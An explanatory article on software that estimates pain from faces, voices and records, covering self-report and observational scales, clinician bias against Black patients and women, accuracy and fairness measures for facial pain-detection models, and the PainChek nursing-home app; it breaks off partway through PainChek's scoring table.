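# Machine pain assessment and the patient's own report

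## How pain is measured and whose reports are doubted

Machine pain assessment is the use of software to estimate how much pain a person is in. Some systems analyse video of a face or a recording of a voice, and others use an X-ray or medical records. General-purpose language models can also produce a pain score from a written description of a patient. Related software calculates an opioid risk score, which is meant to predict overdose or addiction in people who take opioids (strong painkillers such as morphine). This score does not measure pain, but it can affect whether a person in pain gets a prescription.

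In ordinary care, clinicians learn about pain mainly from the patient's self-report, given in words or as a number. Software adds a model's estimate, which can disagree with the self-report. How to interpret a disagreement depends heavily on whether the patient can report pain at all. Someone with an arthritic knee usually can, someone with advanced dementia may not be able to, and a newborn never can. For patients who cannot, the alternative to the model's estimate is another person's judgement.

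### What counts as pain

Most clinicians and researchers take their definition of pain from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which revised it in 2020 for the first time since 1979. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of argument behind the change. The IASP now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that does. The 1979 version referred to experiences "described in terms of such damage". The task force dropped that phrase because it seemed to require speech, and they wanted the definition to cover newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and animals.

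Six notes accompany the definition. One separates pain, which is an experience, from nociception, which is activity in the nervous system in response to a harmful stimulus. Pain behaviour is what others can see or hear, such as a grimace, a groan or a limp, and self-report is what the person says. When somebody touches a hot pan, all four usually occur together. But a person with phantom limb pain feels pain in an amputated leg, where no tissue remains to be damaged, and may report severe pain while sitting still. Raja and colleagues also mention osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the damage visible on a scan often matches the patient's pain poorly.

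Another note reads, "A person's report of an experience as pain should be respected." This wording is weaker than in earlier versions. The 1979 note called for clinicians to accept such reports as pain even without tissue damage. The task force's 2019 draft had "accepted as such and respected", but the final text dropped "accepted as such". Some public comments on the note were about people misrepresenting pain for gain, though Raja and colleagues do not say that these comments prompted the cut.

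Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, point out that respecting a report differs from believing it. On their view, a clinician who finds no sign of tissue damage may respect the patient's distress and still decline to call it pain. They would let the observer's view prevail and define pain by its association with a broadened notion of nociception. They concede that this may look like an affront to the patient. Their approach also depends heavily on what an observer can detect. By contrast, the American Society for Pain Management Nursing holds that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists (Herr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024, *ASPMN 2024 Position Statement*).

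### Scales for patients who can answer

The most common tool is the numeric rating scale. *Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods for Physiological Signals for Heat-Based Pain Recognition* describes it as running from 0, "no pain", to 10, "worst pain imaginable". The visual analogue scale puts the same two labels at the ends of a line, and the patient marks a point between them. Young children who can talk choose from a row of drawn faces.

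A pain rating of seven probably does not mean the same to two people. Rosàs Tosas (2021), in *The downgrading of pain sufferers’ credibility*, explains that two people with the same pain could choose different numbers, because each compares it with the worst pain they can imagine, and people differ in what they imagine and in how well they make the comparison. Clinicians sometimes supply reference points. Booker, Nakad and Herr (2020), in *Pain assessment and nonpharmacologic management in older adults*, suggest that a splinter might rate 3 and a broken hip 7, but they reserve such examples for patients who are struggling with the scale or who ask for help. The range of the scale also varies. Bedside prompts from LHSC, a Canadian hospital organisation, ask for a number from 1 to 10, which leaves no zero for "no pain".

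Pain scores are more reliable for comparing one patient's pain over time than for comparing different patients. Booker and colleagues advise nurses to use the same tool each time and to watch how the score changes. Nurses can learn something about a patient's pain when the score falls from 7 to 4 after a dose of medicine, but they can't conclude that a patient who reports a 7 hurts more than another who reports a 5. Booker and colleagues also consider an intensity score alone inadequate for guiding treatment, and want nurses to ask how pain affects movement and sleep.

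Self-reports can understate pain, not just exaggerate it as sceptics tend to fear. According to Booker and colleagues, many older patients report less pain than they have, out of fear or stoicism or because they think pain is a normal part of ageing. Poor memory can also make reports inaccurate, so nurses do better to ask about pain "right now" than about last week.

Some evidence that patients rate their pain consistently comes from *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable in awake non-verbal intensive care* (Waydhas, Ull and colleagues, 2024), a study of 75 awake patients on ventilators in a German surgical intensive care unit. None could speak or communicate adequately by gesture, writing or picture boards, so they answered by looking at an eye-tracking screen. Their pain ratings from 0 to 10 correlated strongly with their answers to a separate five-level question about pain and discomfort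 (r = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so they were evidently not choosing at random. The result does not show that a patient with unchanged pain would give the same number an hour later, or that two patients' numbers are comparable.

### Scales for patients who cannot answer

An observational scale is a checklist that another person uses to score a patient's pain from behaviour. Waydhas and colleagues used the Behavioral Pain Scale, on which an observer gives 1 to 4 points each for facial expression, arm movement and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator. The total runs from 3 (no pain) to 12.

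The 75 patients averaged 3.25 on this scale, close to its floor. They averaged 3.95 out of 10 by self-report, and the two measures showed no correlation (r = −0.14). An observer relying on the scale would have concluded that almost none of them were in pain. These results call for some caution because one experienced surgeon did all the scoring and every patient was at rest. The scale might do better during a painful procedure. Most of the patients had spinal cord injuries, which can stop the arms from moving, but the result was the same in those without such injuries. Nearly everyone scored 3, which also left little variation to correlate with the self-reports. In practice, this means that a low score cannot distinguish moderate pain from no pain in patients lying still.

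*Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* lists several tools designed for people with dementia, including PAINAD and the Abbey Pain Scale, which cover overlapping signs such as facial expression, vocal sounds, breathing and body movement. Some of the tools work better while the person is moving than at rest, and no single behaviour is specific to pain. According to IASP's *pain management in dementia*, more than 35 observational tools exist, but their validation and use in practice are generally poor. Agitation can be a sign of pain, but carers often treat the agitation itself with antipsychotic drugs.

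### The order in which clinicians assess pain

Nursing guidance puts these sources in order. In Skyscape's *Hierarchy of Importance of Pain Measures*, which draws on a 2011 position statement by Herr and colleagues, the clinician first tries to obtain a self-report. The clinician next considers the patient's condition. If someone has just had an operation known to be painful, staff may assume pain is present. Then the clinician observes behaviour and consults a relative or carer who knows the patient. Vital signs such as heart rate come late because they are the least sensitive indicators and can change for other reasons. The last step is an analgesic trial, in which the clinician gives a painkiller and watches whether the behaviour changes.

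In 2020, Booker and colleagues changed the order for older adults, placing possible causes of pain before the patient's own report. A nurse who already knows that a patient has arthritis can then ask a specific question, such as "Do you have pain in your knees right now?", even if the patient is inclined to say that nothing hurts. The patient's answer still carries as much weight, and Booker and colleagues consider an analgesic trial unnecessary to confirm pain in older adults who can report it.

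Federal law requires US nursing homes to carry out an assessment in which nurses ask residents about their pain over the past five days. Staff make their own assessment only if a resident cannot answer. Nunes, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple imputation to quantify misclassification in observational studies of the cognitively impaired*, analysed the records of 1,930,192 people newly admitted in 2016. Among residents who answered for themselves, 66.0% of those with little or no cognitive impairment reported pain, compared with 34.0% of those with severe impairment. There was still a gap among residents assessed by staff, who recorded pain in 50.8% of the less impaired and 36.2% of the severely impaired.

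Other research suggests that cognitive impairment does not dull pain. Nunes and colleagues therefore estimated how often pain would have been recorded in the severely impaired residents if their cognition had been intact. The actual rates fell short of these estimates by 10.2 percentage points for self-report and 7.2 for staff assessment. Other differences between the groups, such as fewer recorded diagnoses of arthritis among the severely impaired, thus explain much of the raw gap. If homes also overlook arthritis in people who cannot report it, the true shortfall is larger. Treatment followed the same pattern as the records, with 46.3% of severely impaired residents receiving no drugs for pain, compared with 23.6% of the least impaired.

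Relatives could fill some of the gap, but staff do not always ask them to. In a 2026 survey of dementia care, *Observing and treating pain in people living with dementia*, 81.1% of family and other informal carers said they often notice and report behaviour related to pain, but only 22.6% said anyone had explicitly asked them to.

### Whose pain clinicians underestimate

Patients who can speak may still not be believed when they report pain. *Key Roles of Epistemic Humility in OB/GYN Care of Patients* (Gillespie, 2025) cites evidence that clinicians' estimates of pain during the insertion of intrauterine contraceptive devices were, on average, nearly 50% lower than patients' own ratings. It also describes scores of patients who reported excruciating pain during egg retrieval, a fertility procedure, while staff carried on. Their reports were accurate evidence of a drug failure, as investigators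 later found that saline had replaced the opioid fentanyl for at least five months.

Clinicians underestimate some patients' pain more than others'. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reported a series of experiments in which white and Black Americans, including registered nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. Two further experiments suggested that this assumption stems from perceived social status rather than race as such.

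Hoffman and colleagues followed this up in 2016 with two studies of false beliefs about biology, one surveying white members of the public and the other surveying 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in training). *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of the first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the trainees held such false beliefs, according to *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*. These trainees rated Black patients' pain lower than white patients' and recommended worse treatment. The other trainees rated Black patients' pain higher and showed no racial bias in their treatment recommendations. The beliefs are therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the participants were judging hypothetical patients, and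 a survey cannot show that correcting the beliefs would change what doctors do.

Studies of actual treatment find racial gaps too. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes a study in which Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers in emergency departments less often than white patients did, despite similar reports of pain. Patients can also be treated worse without getting fewer opioids. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* cites a Johns Hopkins study, presented in 2024, in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than white patients to be prescribed opioids alone, rather than a combination of drugs that controls pain better and carries less risk of dependence.

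A 2026 review of research on muscle and joint pain, *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, found six articles on how a patient's sex affects clinicians' assessments. Clinicians tended to see women's pain as more exaggerated, more emotional in origin and less credible, particularly when no pathology was evident. But one study found that clinicians treated women's reports of greater pain as credible.

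Hospital records show what happens after the assessment:

- *The Importance of Gender-Sensitive Health Care* summarises a prospective study of 981 emergency patients with acute abdominal pain. Women and men gave comparable pain scores, yet 60% of women and 67% of men received adequate pain medication. Male and female doctors alike were less likely to prescribe an analgesic to women.
- A retrospective study from 2026, *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, found that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose. Pain scores, triage categories (the urgency that staff assign on arrival) and final diagnoses differed little between the sexes.
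- *Unequal Relief*, also from 2026, looked at chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart. Staff were less likely to triage women as urgent, and men had higher odds of receiving morphine even after adjustment for urgency. Fentanyl use did not differ, so part of the gap may lie in which opioid doctors chose.

A 16-minute delay is short, but earlier studies found delays of 14 and 16 minutes, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* notes that some emergency-department studies report no difference between the sexes, or more frequent analgesic use in women.

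### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Gillespie applies it to cases where clinicians discount patients' first-person accounts because the patients belong to a stigmatised group or lack technical knowledge.

The definition requires both doubt and prejudice. A doctor who doubts an accurate report because somebody mixed up the files makes an error that does not come from prejudice. A difference in waiting times does not prove that staff disbelieved anyone, since a delay can also depend on who is on shift or which patients ask twice. Rosàs Tosas adds a cause that is harder to classify, the widespread medical belief that real pathology always leaves objective tissue damage. A clinician who discounts pain because the scan is clean may hold no prejudice against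 the patient's group, but the patient still goes without relief.

The term also fits poorly when a patient gives no testimony. A person with severe dementia who groans while being dressed has made no statement for anyone to doubt. "Under-treatment", meaning pain left without the relief that the patient's condition and wishes warrant, covers both patients whose reports are doubted and patients who give none.

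### How to read an accuracy figure

Studies of pain software report a few standard measures, which are easiest to understand with made-up numbers. Suppose a system assesses 100 patients, 40 of whom are in pain.

| | In pain | Not in pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags pain | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| System flags no pain | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people in pain whom the system detects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The miss rate is the share it fails to detect, 10 of 40, or 25%. Specificity is the share of people not in pain whom it does not flag, 54 of 60, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are in pain, 30 of 36, or 83%.

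Precision depends on how common pain is. On a ward where only 20 of 100 patients are in pain, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 15 of them and wrongly flag 8 others, and its precision would drop to 65%. An overall figure can also hide poor performance for one group. If 30 of the 40 patients in pain came from one group and 10 from another, and the system detected 25 of the 30 but only 5 of the 10, its miss rates would be 17% and 50%.

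Filling in the table requires knowing who is in pain. Researchers can use self-report for patients who can answer, but they have to use an observer's score for those who cannot. Developers often use the same score as the label, the value they train a model to reproduce. A model trained to match the Behavioral Pain Scale on patients like those Waydhas and colleagues studied could agree with the scale almost perfectly and still give scores indicating little or no pain to people who, once they had a way to answer, rated their pain at about 4 out of 10.

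## Reading pain from faces: the shoulder-pain videos

Much of the research on detecting pain from faces uses one collection of videos, the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive. Researchers at the University of Northern British Columbia and McMaster University recruited 129 people with shoulder pain and filmed their faces while they moved each arm. In *Painful Data*, Lucey, Cohn and colleagues describe the part they released to other researchers in 2011, which has 200 videos of 25 participants, or 48,398 frames. Prkachin and Hammal (2021) report in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* that this part had been used in about 41% of the published work in the field by 2019.

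Everyone in the archive could report their pain. The main argument for the software is that it could help people who can't, such as those with advanced dementia, so its developers have mostly worked with the wrong patients. The archive's advantage is that researchers can compare each face with a self-report. Participants lifted and rotated each arm in turn, and after each test they used a visual analogue scale to mark the worst pain it had caused. *Head movements and postures as pain behavior* reports average ratings of 4.8 out of 10 for the painful arm and 1.4 for the other, so some of the comparison movements hurt too.

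### From a video frame to a score

The scoring depends on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks down any expression into 44 numbered action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. A trained coder scores the intensity of most AUs in the video from 0 (absent) to 5 (as strong as possible). Learning the system takes about 100 hours, and Prkachin and Hammal estimate that coding takes roughly 100 times the length of the footage. No ward could do this routinely, so researchers want to automate it.

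For the archive, three certified coders scored 11 action units that earlier research had linked to pain, and a fourth reviewed their work. Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon had found that a few of these movements carried most of the information about pain. They combined them into the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI), which they tested on all 129 participants in *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression*:

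PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Here "max" means the higher of the two intensities. AU6 and AU7 come from different parts of the same muscle around the eye, and AU9 and AU10 from neighbouring muscles that lift the upper lip, so adding both members of a pair would come close to counting one movement twice. Eye closure (AU43) is either 0 or 1. The highest possible score is therefore 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. A made-up frame of somebody wincing might work out as follows:

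| Action unit | Movement | Intensity | Contribution to PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowered | 2 | 2 |
| AU6 | Cheeks raised | 3 | 3 |
| AU7 | Eyelids tightened | 1 | none (AU6 is higher) |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkled | 0 | none (AU10 is higher) |
| AU10 | Upper lip raised | 2 | 2 |
| AU43 | Eyes closed | 1 | 1 |
| | | **PSPI** | **8** |

Software that follows the human procedure first finds the face in the frame. It then places landmarks around features such as the eyes, brows and mouth (Lucey and colleagues used 66 points) and corrects for the size and tilt of the head. From the shape and texture of the face, it estimates the intensity of each action unit, then applies the formula. Other systems skip the action units and learn to predict PSPI directly from images labelled with the human coders' scores. Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic coding of facial expressions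 of pain*, prefer estimating action units first because a person can then check which movements produced the score.

The longer route works only if the software detects action units well, and Lautenbacher and colleagues found that FaceReader 7, a leading commercial program, did not. They applied painful heat to the legs of 40 healthy adults and compared the program's output with human coding of 400 short clips. Averaged over 20 action units, the program detected 36% of the movements the coders recorded, and only 43% of its detections matched theirs. It detected 63% of lowered brows but only 15% of raised cheeks and 27% of raised upper lips. Such misses would lower the PSPI of a visibly wincing person. The program over-reported eye closure, recording it in 136 clips when the coders had seen it in 56. Precision was lower for participants aged 40 to 65 than for those aged 20 to 39.

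### What the face shows and what the person reports

A model trained to reproduce PSPI learns to recognise facial movement, so its output is informative about pain only to the extent that people's faces move when they hurt. Lucey and colleagues illustrate their paper with four videos in which PSPI and the participant's own rating often differ. One participant rated their pain at 9 and had a peak PSPI of 6, while another rated it at 7 and had a peak PSPI of 14. The other two both rated their pain at 6 and had a peak PSPI of 6.

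Four examples can't establish how well PSPI tracks self-report in general. The closest Lucey and colleagues come to an overall figure is for human observers, who watched each video and rated the person's pain from 0 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.74 with the self-reports. This is a strong correlation, but it leaves nearly half the variation in self-reports unexplained (0.74 squared is 0.55). The observers were also trained and judged whole videos, so they could use cues that PSPI omits, such as head movement.

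The observers missed pain more often than they saw pain that participants did not report. They saw no pain in 92 of the 200 videos, but participants gave a rating of 0 in only 35. In at least 57 videos, then, the participant reported pain that a trained observer did not see. Many of these ratings may have been only 1, but the totals imply that at least 15 were 2 or higher.

Some people's faces hardly react to pain. Lautenbacher and colleagues started with 126 participants and excluded 44 because their faces did not respond reliably to the heat, so FaceReader did poorly even on people who were relatively easy to read. Prkachin and Hammal report that a significant proportion of people in pain studies show no behavioural sign of it. They conclude that a grimace should be taken seriously, but that a still face does not rule out pain. A low PSPI is therefore weak grounds for doubting a patient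 who reports a 7. If the patient can't speak, a low score does not establish whether they are in pain, and staff still need to complete the rest of the usual assessment.

Developers could avoid part of this problem by using self-reports as the label. Prkachin and Hammal found four studies that had tried this with the archive. One of the models needed earlier ratings from the same person, so it could not work on a new patient. A later model instead used age, gender and complexion to allow for differences between people. Self-reports also provide far less training data. The coders supplied a PSPI score for all 48,398 frames, but the participants rated their pain only once per video on each scale, which leaves 200 examples.

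### Accuracy and miss rates for men and women

Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, used the archive to test whether models detect pain equally well in men and women. They trained four models to classify single frames as "pain" or "no pain". Two were support vector machines (SVMs), an older technique that separates two classes of data with a boundary, which was linear in one model and curved in the other (the "RBF" version). The others were a convolutional neural network (CNN), which combines local patterns in an image, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

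Green and colleagues counted any frame with a PSPI above 0 as pain, which is a low threshold. Keeping one's eyes shut is enough to score 1, and 5,260 of the archive's 8,369 "pain" frames score only 1 or 2. The remaining 40,029 frames, about five-sixths of the total, score 0, so a program that labeled every test frame "no pain" would be right about 83% of the time.

All four models did much better than that, with overall accuracy between 95% and 98%. Green and colleagues also published how many answers were right and wrong for each sex, so readers can calculate the miss rates and the false-alarm rates (the share of no-pain frames that a model flagged).

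| Model | Overall accuracy | Miss rate, men | Miss rate, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 98.1% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| RBF SVM | 97.1% | 18.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| CNN | 96.4% | 14.5% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Linear SVM | 95.1% | 17.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

Every model missed pain in men about twice as often as in women. The RBF SVM classified 97% of frames correctly but missed nearly a fifth of the men's pain frames.

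One likely reason is that the models had fewer examples of men in pain. To balance pain and no-pain frames before training, Green and colleagues generated extra pain frames by blending existing ones from the same person. Because the women already had more pain frames, this step turned a nearly even training set into one with 20,630 images of men and 27,384 of women. But the archive has only 12 men and 13 women, so a couple of men with unusual expressions could produce much of the gap. The gap could therefore be reversed in a hospital, where a model might well miss more pain in women.

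Green and colleagues scored the models on seven measures of fairness, and no model was best on all of them. Some of these measures are misleading here because the base rates differ: 11.5% of the men's test frames showed pain, compared with 23.2% of the women's. "Disparate impact" divides the share of men's frames that a model flags by the share of women's frames it flags, and 1 is supposed to be the ideal value. A model that made no mistakes would score 0.50. The linear SVM scored best, at 0.51, because its 130 false alarms on men's frames outnumbered the 94 pain frames it missed. "Demographic parity", the difference between the same two shares, has the same flaw. Green and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is conclusive on these data.

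Comparing accuracy between the sexes doesn't work well either. The CNN was slightly more accurate for men (96.9%) than for women (95.9%), even though its miss rate for men was more than double its rate for women. Men had so few pain frames that missing many of them barely affected overall accuracy. The RBF SVM had the smallest accuracy gap of the four models but the largest gap in miss rates. The miss rate matters most for a patient whose pain might go untreated, but it is best read alongside the false-alarm rate, since a model could eliminate misses by flagging everyone.

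### The same people in training and testing

All of these figures are probably too optimistic. Green and colleagues used 60% of each participant's frames for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so every person in the test set was also in the training set. A typical video has about 240 frames, and frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. A model could do well by matching a test frame to a similar one of the same person, without learning anything that applies to new people. A fairer test would hold out all the frames of some participants, but with 25 people this leaves few to train on. Prkachin and Hammal cite research on action-unit detectors in which performance levelled off only at about 60 participants.

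*Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics* (Dai, Broekens and Truong, 2019) describes work towards a robot that could guide people through shoulder exercises and notice when a movement hurt. The first model, an SVM that used action units, reached 85% accuracy on the archive, again with the same people in training and testing. When the researchers tried it live on a laptop camera, it classified every facial movement as pain. The "no pain" faces in its training data had been almost motionless, so the model had learned to tell moving faces from still ones.

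Dai and colleagues then added thousands of photographs of happy, sad, angry and other faces as more examples of "no pain", and trained a CNN on the combined set. Its accuracy rose to about 97%, but in live use it classified every face as "no pain", including those of people pretending to be in pain. After further tests, they concluded that it had learned the pain expressions of the 25 individuals in the archive. These live trials were informal and used posed expressions, so they illustrate how such models can fail but don't reliably show how often they do.

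The best of their models, an SVM trained on the mixture, seemed to work on live faces, but it barely distinguished pain from no pain when they tested it on the other widely used dataset, the BioVid Heat Pain Database. BioVid has recordings of 87 people without painful heat and at four heat intensities adjusted to what each person could tolerate. The label is the intensity of the heat, so it doesn't depend on the person's face or their own rating. Under the strictest rule that Dai and colleagues tried, which required five consecutive frames of detected pain, the model flagged 38.5% of clips at the highest intensity and 27.5% of clips without painful heat. Many BioVid participants had kept their eyes closed and their faces still, unlike the people in the shoulder videos.

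Newer models also lose accuracy when they move between datasets. Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, reviewed 25 studies, one of which reported 98.8% accuracy on the shoulder archive and 78% in a cross-dataset test on BioVid. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* (El Othmani and Naouali, 2026) includes a table of earlier results in which models trained and tested on the archive had average errors of 0.68 to 0.98 points. For a model trained on the archive and applied to BioVid, the error was 2.31. Part of the increase may come from the change of label, since a model that has learned to score expressions will be marked wrong on anyone who feels the heat but doesn't react. That explanation wouldn't reassure a hospital, which would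 especially want to detect pain in such patients.

### Faces that software fails to detect

A program has to find a face before it can score it for pain. *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on 10,710 portraits made with an image generator. The portraits come in 5,355 pairs, each with one neutral face and one showing either pain or something else, such as laughing or talking. The set is roughly balanced between men and women, between ages 20–35 and 75–93, and among five ethnic groups. No dataset of real people's pain expressions is nearly as balanced.

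They ran the images through FaceReader 9.1, a later version of the program that Lautenbacher and colleagues had tested. It failed to find a face in 4.2% of images overall, but the failures were far from evenly spread:

| Group | Neutral | Other expression | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 6.6% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
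| East Asian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| All | 1.2% | 1.9% | 12.4% |

The program was about ten times as likely to fail on a face in pain as on a neutral one. Taati and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pain expressions in the public datasets used to train such software. The program also failed more often on older faces (6.8%) than on younger ones (1.2%), and more often on men's faces (6.6%) than on women's (2.0%). The failure rate for Black men was 18.8%.

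A monitoring system that alerts a nurse when it can't detect a face does little harm, but one that records the gap as "no pain" would hide pain most often in older patients and those with dark skin. The percentages may not apply to real patients, since a generator prompted for a face in pain might exaggerate the expression. On the other hand, the portraits were sharp and nearly all faced the camera, which can't be expected in footage of patients in bed.

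Among the faces the program did find, the average PSPI was 6.7 for pain and 4.3 for other expressions, which is the right order, but neutral faces averaged 2.9. Green and colleagues counted any score above 0 as pain, so under their rule the average neutral face would count as a face in pain.

Taati and colleagues also tested a model designed for older adults with dementia. It compares each image with a neutral one of the same person to allow for wrinkles and other permanent features. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model scores a random image of pain higher than a random image without pain. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect performance is 1. On the generated faces, the model scored 0.73 for young adults and 0.66 for old adults, and 0.75 for women and 0.67 for men. Its scores for Black faces (0.70) and white faces (0.69) were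 about equal, so the large gap between these groups in the earlier test seems specific to FaceReader's face detection.

Results on real older people are somewhat better. Taati and colleagues used videos of 95 adults from a dataset held by the University of Regina in Canada. About half of the adults had severe dementia and lived in care homes. The AUROC was 0.79 for people with dementia and 0.76 for the others. But only 12.5% of the frames showed pain, and the model's average precision across all alert thresholds was 0.35, so roughly two out of three flagged frames were false alarms. Adding the generated older faces to the training data raised average precision to 0.37, while the AUROC for people with dementia fell to 0.78.

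An earlier study, also led by Taati and described by Prkachin and Hammal, found that existing software placed facial landmarks less accurately on people with dementia than on older people living independently. Retraining the software on faces from both groups reduced the errors. It detected action units no less accurately in people with dementia, but possibly only because it did so poorly for everyone. These errors are unfortunate because the expressions seem to be informative. In another study that Prkachin and Hammal cite, people with dementia reacted to pain with stronger facial expressions than other participants did, including when they could not give a valid rating. PainChek, a commercial phone app for such patients, combines a face scan with observations of the voice, movement and behaviour.

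### Bias in the labels

Software that finds every face equally well will still reproduce the errors of the people who supplied its labels. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, measured one such error with deepfakes. They took 100 photographs of Black and white people with pained expressions and altered the apparent race (through skin tone and a more neutral hairstyle), age, or both in each, which produced four versions of every face with the same expression. They used separate software to check that the facial landmarks had not moved, and converted all the images to greyscale.

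They then asked 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American platform for online piecework, and 1,200 people on a Chinese equivalent to rate the action units, and calculated PSPI from the ratings. On the American platform, faces averaged 11.9 when they appeared white and 10.8 when they appeared Black, a difference of about 10%. The Chinese raters' averages were lower, at 10.6 and 9.6, but the gap was almost the same. Faces that appeared older scored 3% to 5% higher than the same faces made to look young.

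The racial gap runs in the same direction as the bias that Trawalter and colleagues found among nurses and members of the public, but it may have a different cause. Raters gave the lighter versions higher scores mainly for the lowered brow, the tightened eyelids and the wrinkled nose, and gave the darker versions slightly higher scores for raised cheeks and a raised upper lip. Prejudice might produce this pattern, but creases around the brow and nose may also be harder to see on darker skin in a greyscale photograph. Either cause would have the same effect on a patient. The raters were members of the public who had passed a short screening test, and certified coders like those who worked on the shoulder videos might show a smaller gap.

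Liu and colleagues then trained a model on these ratings and measured fairness by how much its predictions differed between the lighter and darker versions of a face. With the original ratings as labels, the difference was 1.29%. When they labelled both versions with the average of their two ratings, it fell to 0.97%. They also tried giving the model the person's race, gender and age so that it could adjust for them. This made its estimates more accurate but widened the difference to 13.4%. They measured accuracy on only 40 test images, against the scores of a single pain doctor who may also have been biased. Still, the result suggests that developers can't count on a model to correct a bias just because it has the relevant information.

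### Results from hospitals

Hospital studies have become more common since 2024, and several report good results. The review by Cascella and colleagues covers several with surgical patients, including these:

- Park and colleagues (2024) recorded 155 patients after stomach surgery. A model that used their faces reached an AUROC of 0.93, better than models based on vital signs or on a commercial index derived from heart rate.
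- Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,411 images, mostly from patients who had just had an operation. Their model had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting severe pain.
- Tan and colleagues (2025) filmed 200 patients around the time of surgery or another procedure, and reported accuracy and sensitivity of about 92%.

These figures are lower than the best ones from the shoulder archive (the vision transformer of Green and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.997) but far better than the transfer from the archive to BioVid would suggest. This may be because the researchers trained and tested their models on the same kind of patient. If so, a hospital would do better to collect its own recordings than to buy a model developed on the shoulder videos, and a model that works after stomach surgery would need a new test before being used in a dementia ward. Few teams have run such tests. Across all 25 studies,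 accuracy ranged from about 70% to over 90%, and Cascella and colleagues repeatedly found small samples and a lack of validation on outside data. They credit one exception, a multicentre study of surgical patients by Heintz and colleagues (2025), with external validation.

Collecting recordings is hardest for the patients who need the software most, since someone with severe dementia can't consent to being filmed in pain. El Othmani and Naouali tried to get around this by training a model on 50,000 computer-generated examples of pain and unlabeled real recordings. Its average error on the shoulder archive was 0.89 points, within the range of models trained on real labels, and it was 78.3% accurate on BioVid. They report 81.5% accuracy for newborns but call this figure preliminary because the group was small. They have not yet tested the system prospectively on patients. Cole (2026), in *Beyond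 the Pain Scale*, reports that in a University of Virginia project, Cori Espelien is improving the accuracy of facial software meant for infants, people with dementia and patients on breathing tubes, and plans to test it in clinical settings.

The hospital results also do not show whether the gaps between groups persist outside the laboratory. Cascella and colleagues tabulate figures only for whole samples, without separate miss rates for men and women, older patients or patients with darker skin.

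## PainChek in nursing homes: patients who cannot report

PainChek is a phone and tablet app that estimates pain in people who cannot describe it, mainly nursing-home residents with advanced dementia. Researchers at Curtin University in Western Australia developed it under the name ePAT, and a Sydney company now sells it. Staff use the app every day, whereas most of the facial models trained on the shoulder videos have been used only in research. The company says staff at over 2,000 organisations in Australia, New Zealand, the UK and Canada have completed more than 20 million assessments since 2017.

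### From face scan to pain category

A carer points the camera at the resident's face for three seconds while the software checks for nine action units. Six are in the PSPI formula, and the other three are a pulled lip corner, a horizontally stretched mouth and parted lips. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each facial movement and each "yes" adds one point, so a lowered brow counts as much as a scream. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 to 42 severe pain.

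Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, list all 42 items. The last column of this table scores a made-up resident:

| Domain | Items | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (scan) | 9 | Brow lowered, eyelids tightened | 2 |
| Voice | 9 | Groaning, crying, repeated requests for help | 1 |
| Movement | 7 | Guarding a body part, restlessness, pacing | 1 |
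| Behaviour | 7 | Aggression, confusion, distress | 1 |
| Activity | 4 | Resisting care, altered sleep | 1 |
| Body | 6 | Sweating, rapid breathing, a painful medical condition | 1 |
| **Total** | **42** | | **7 (mild pain)** |

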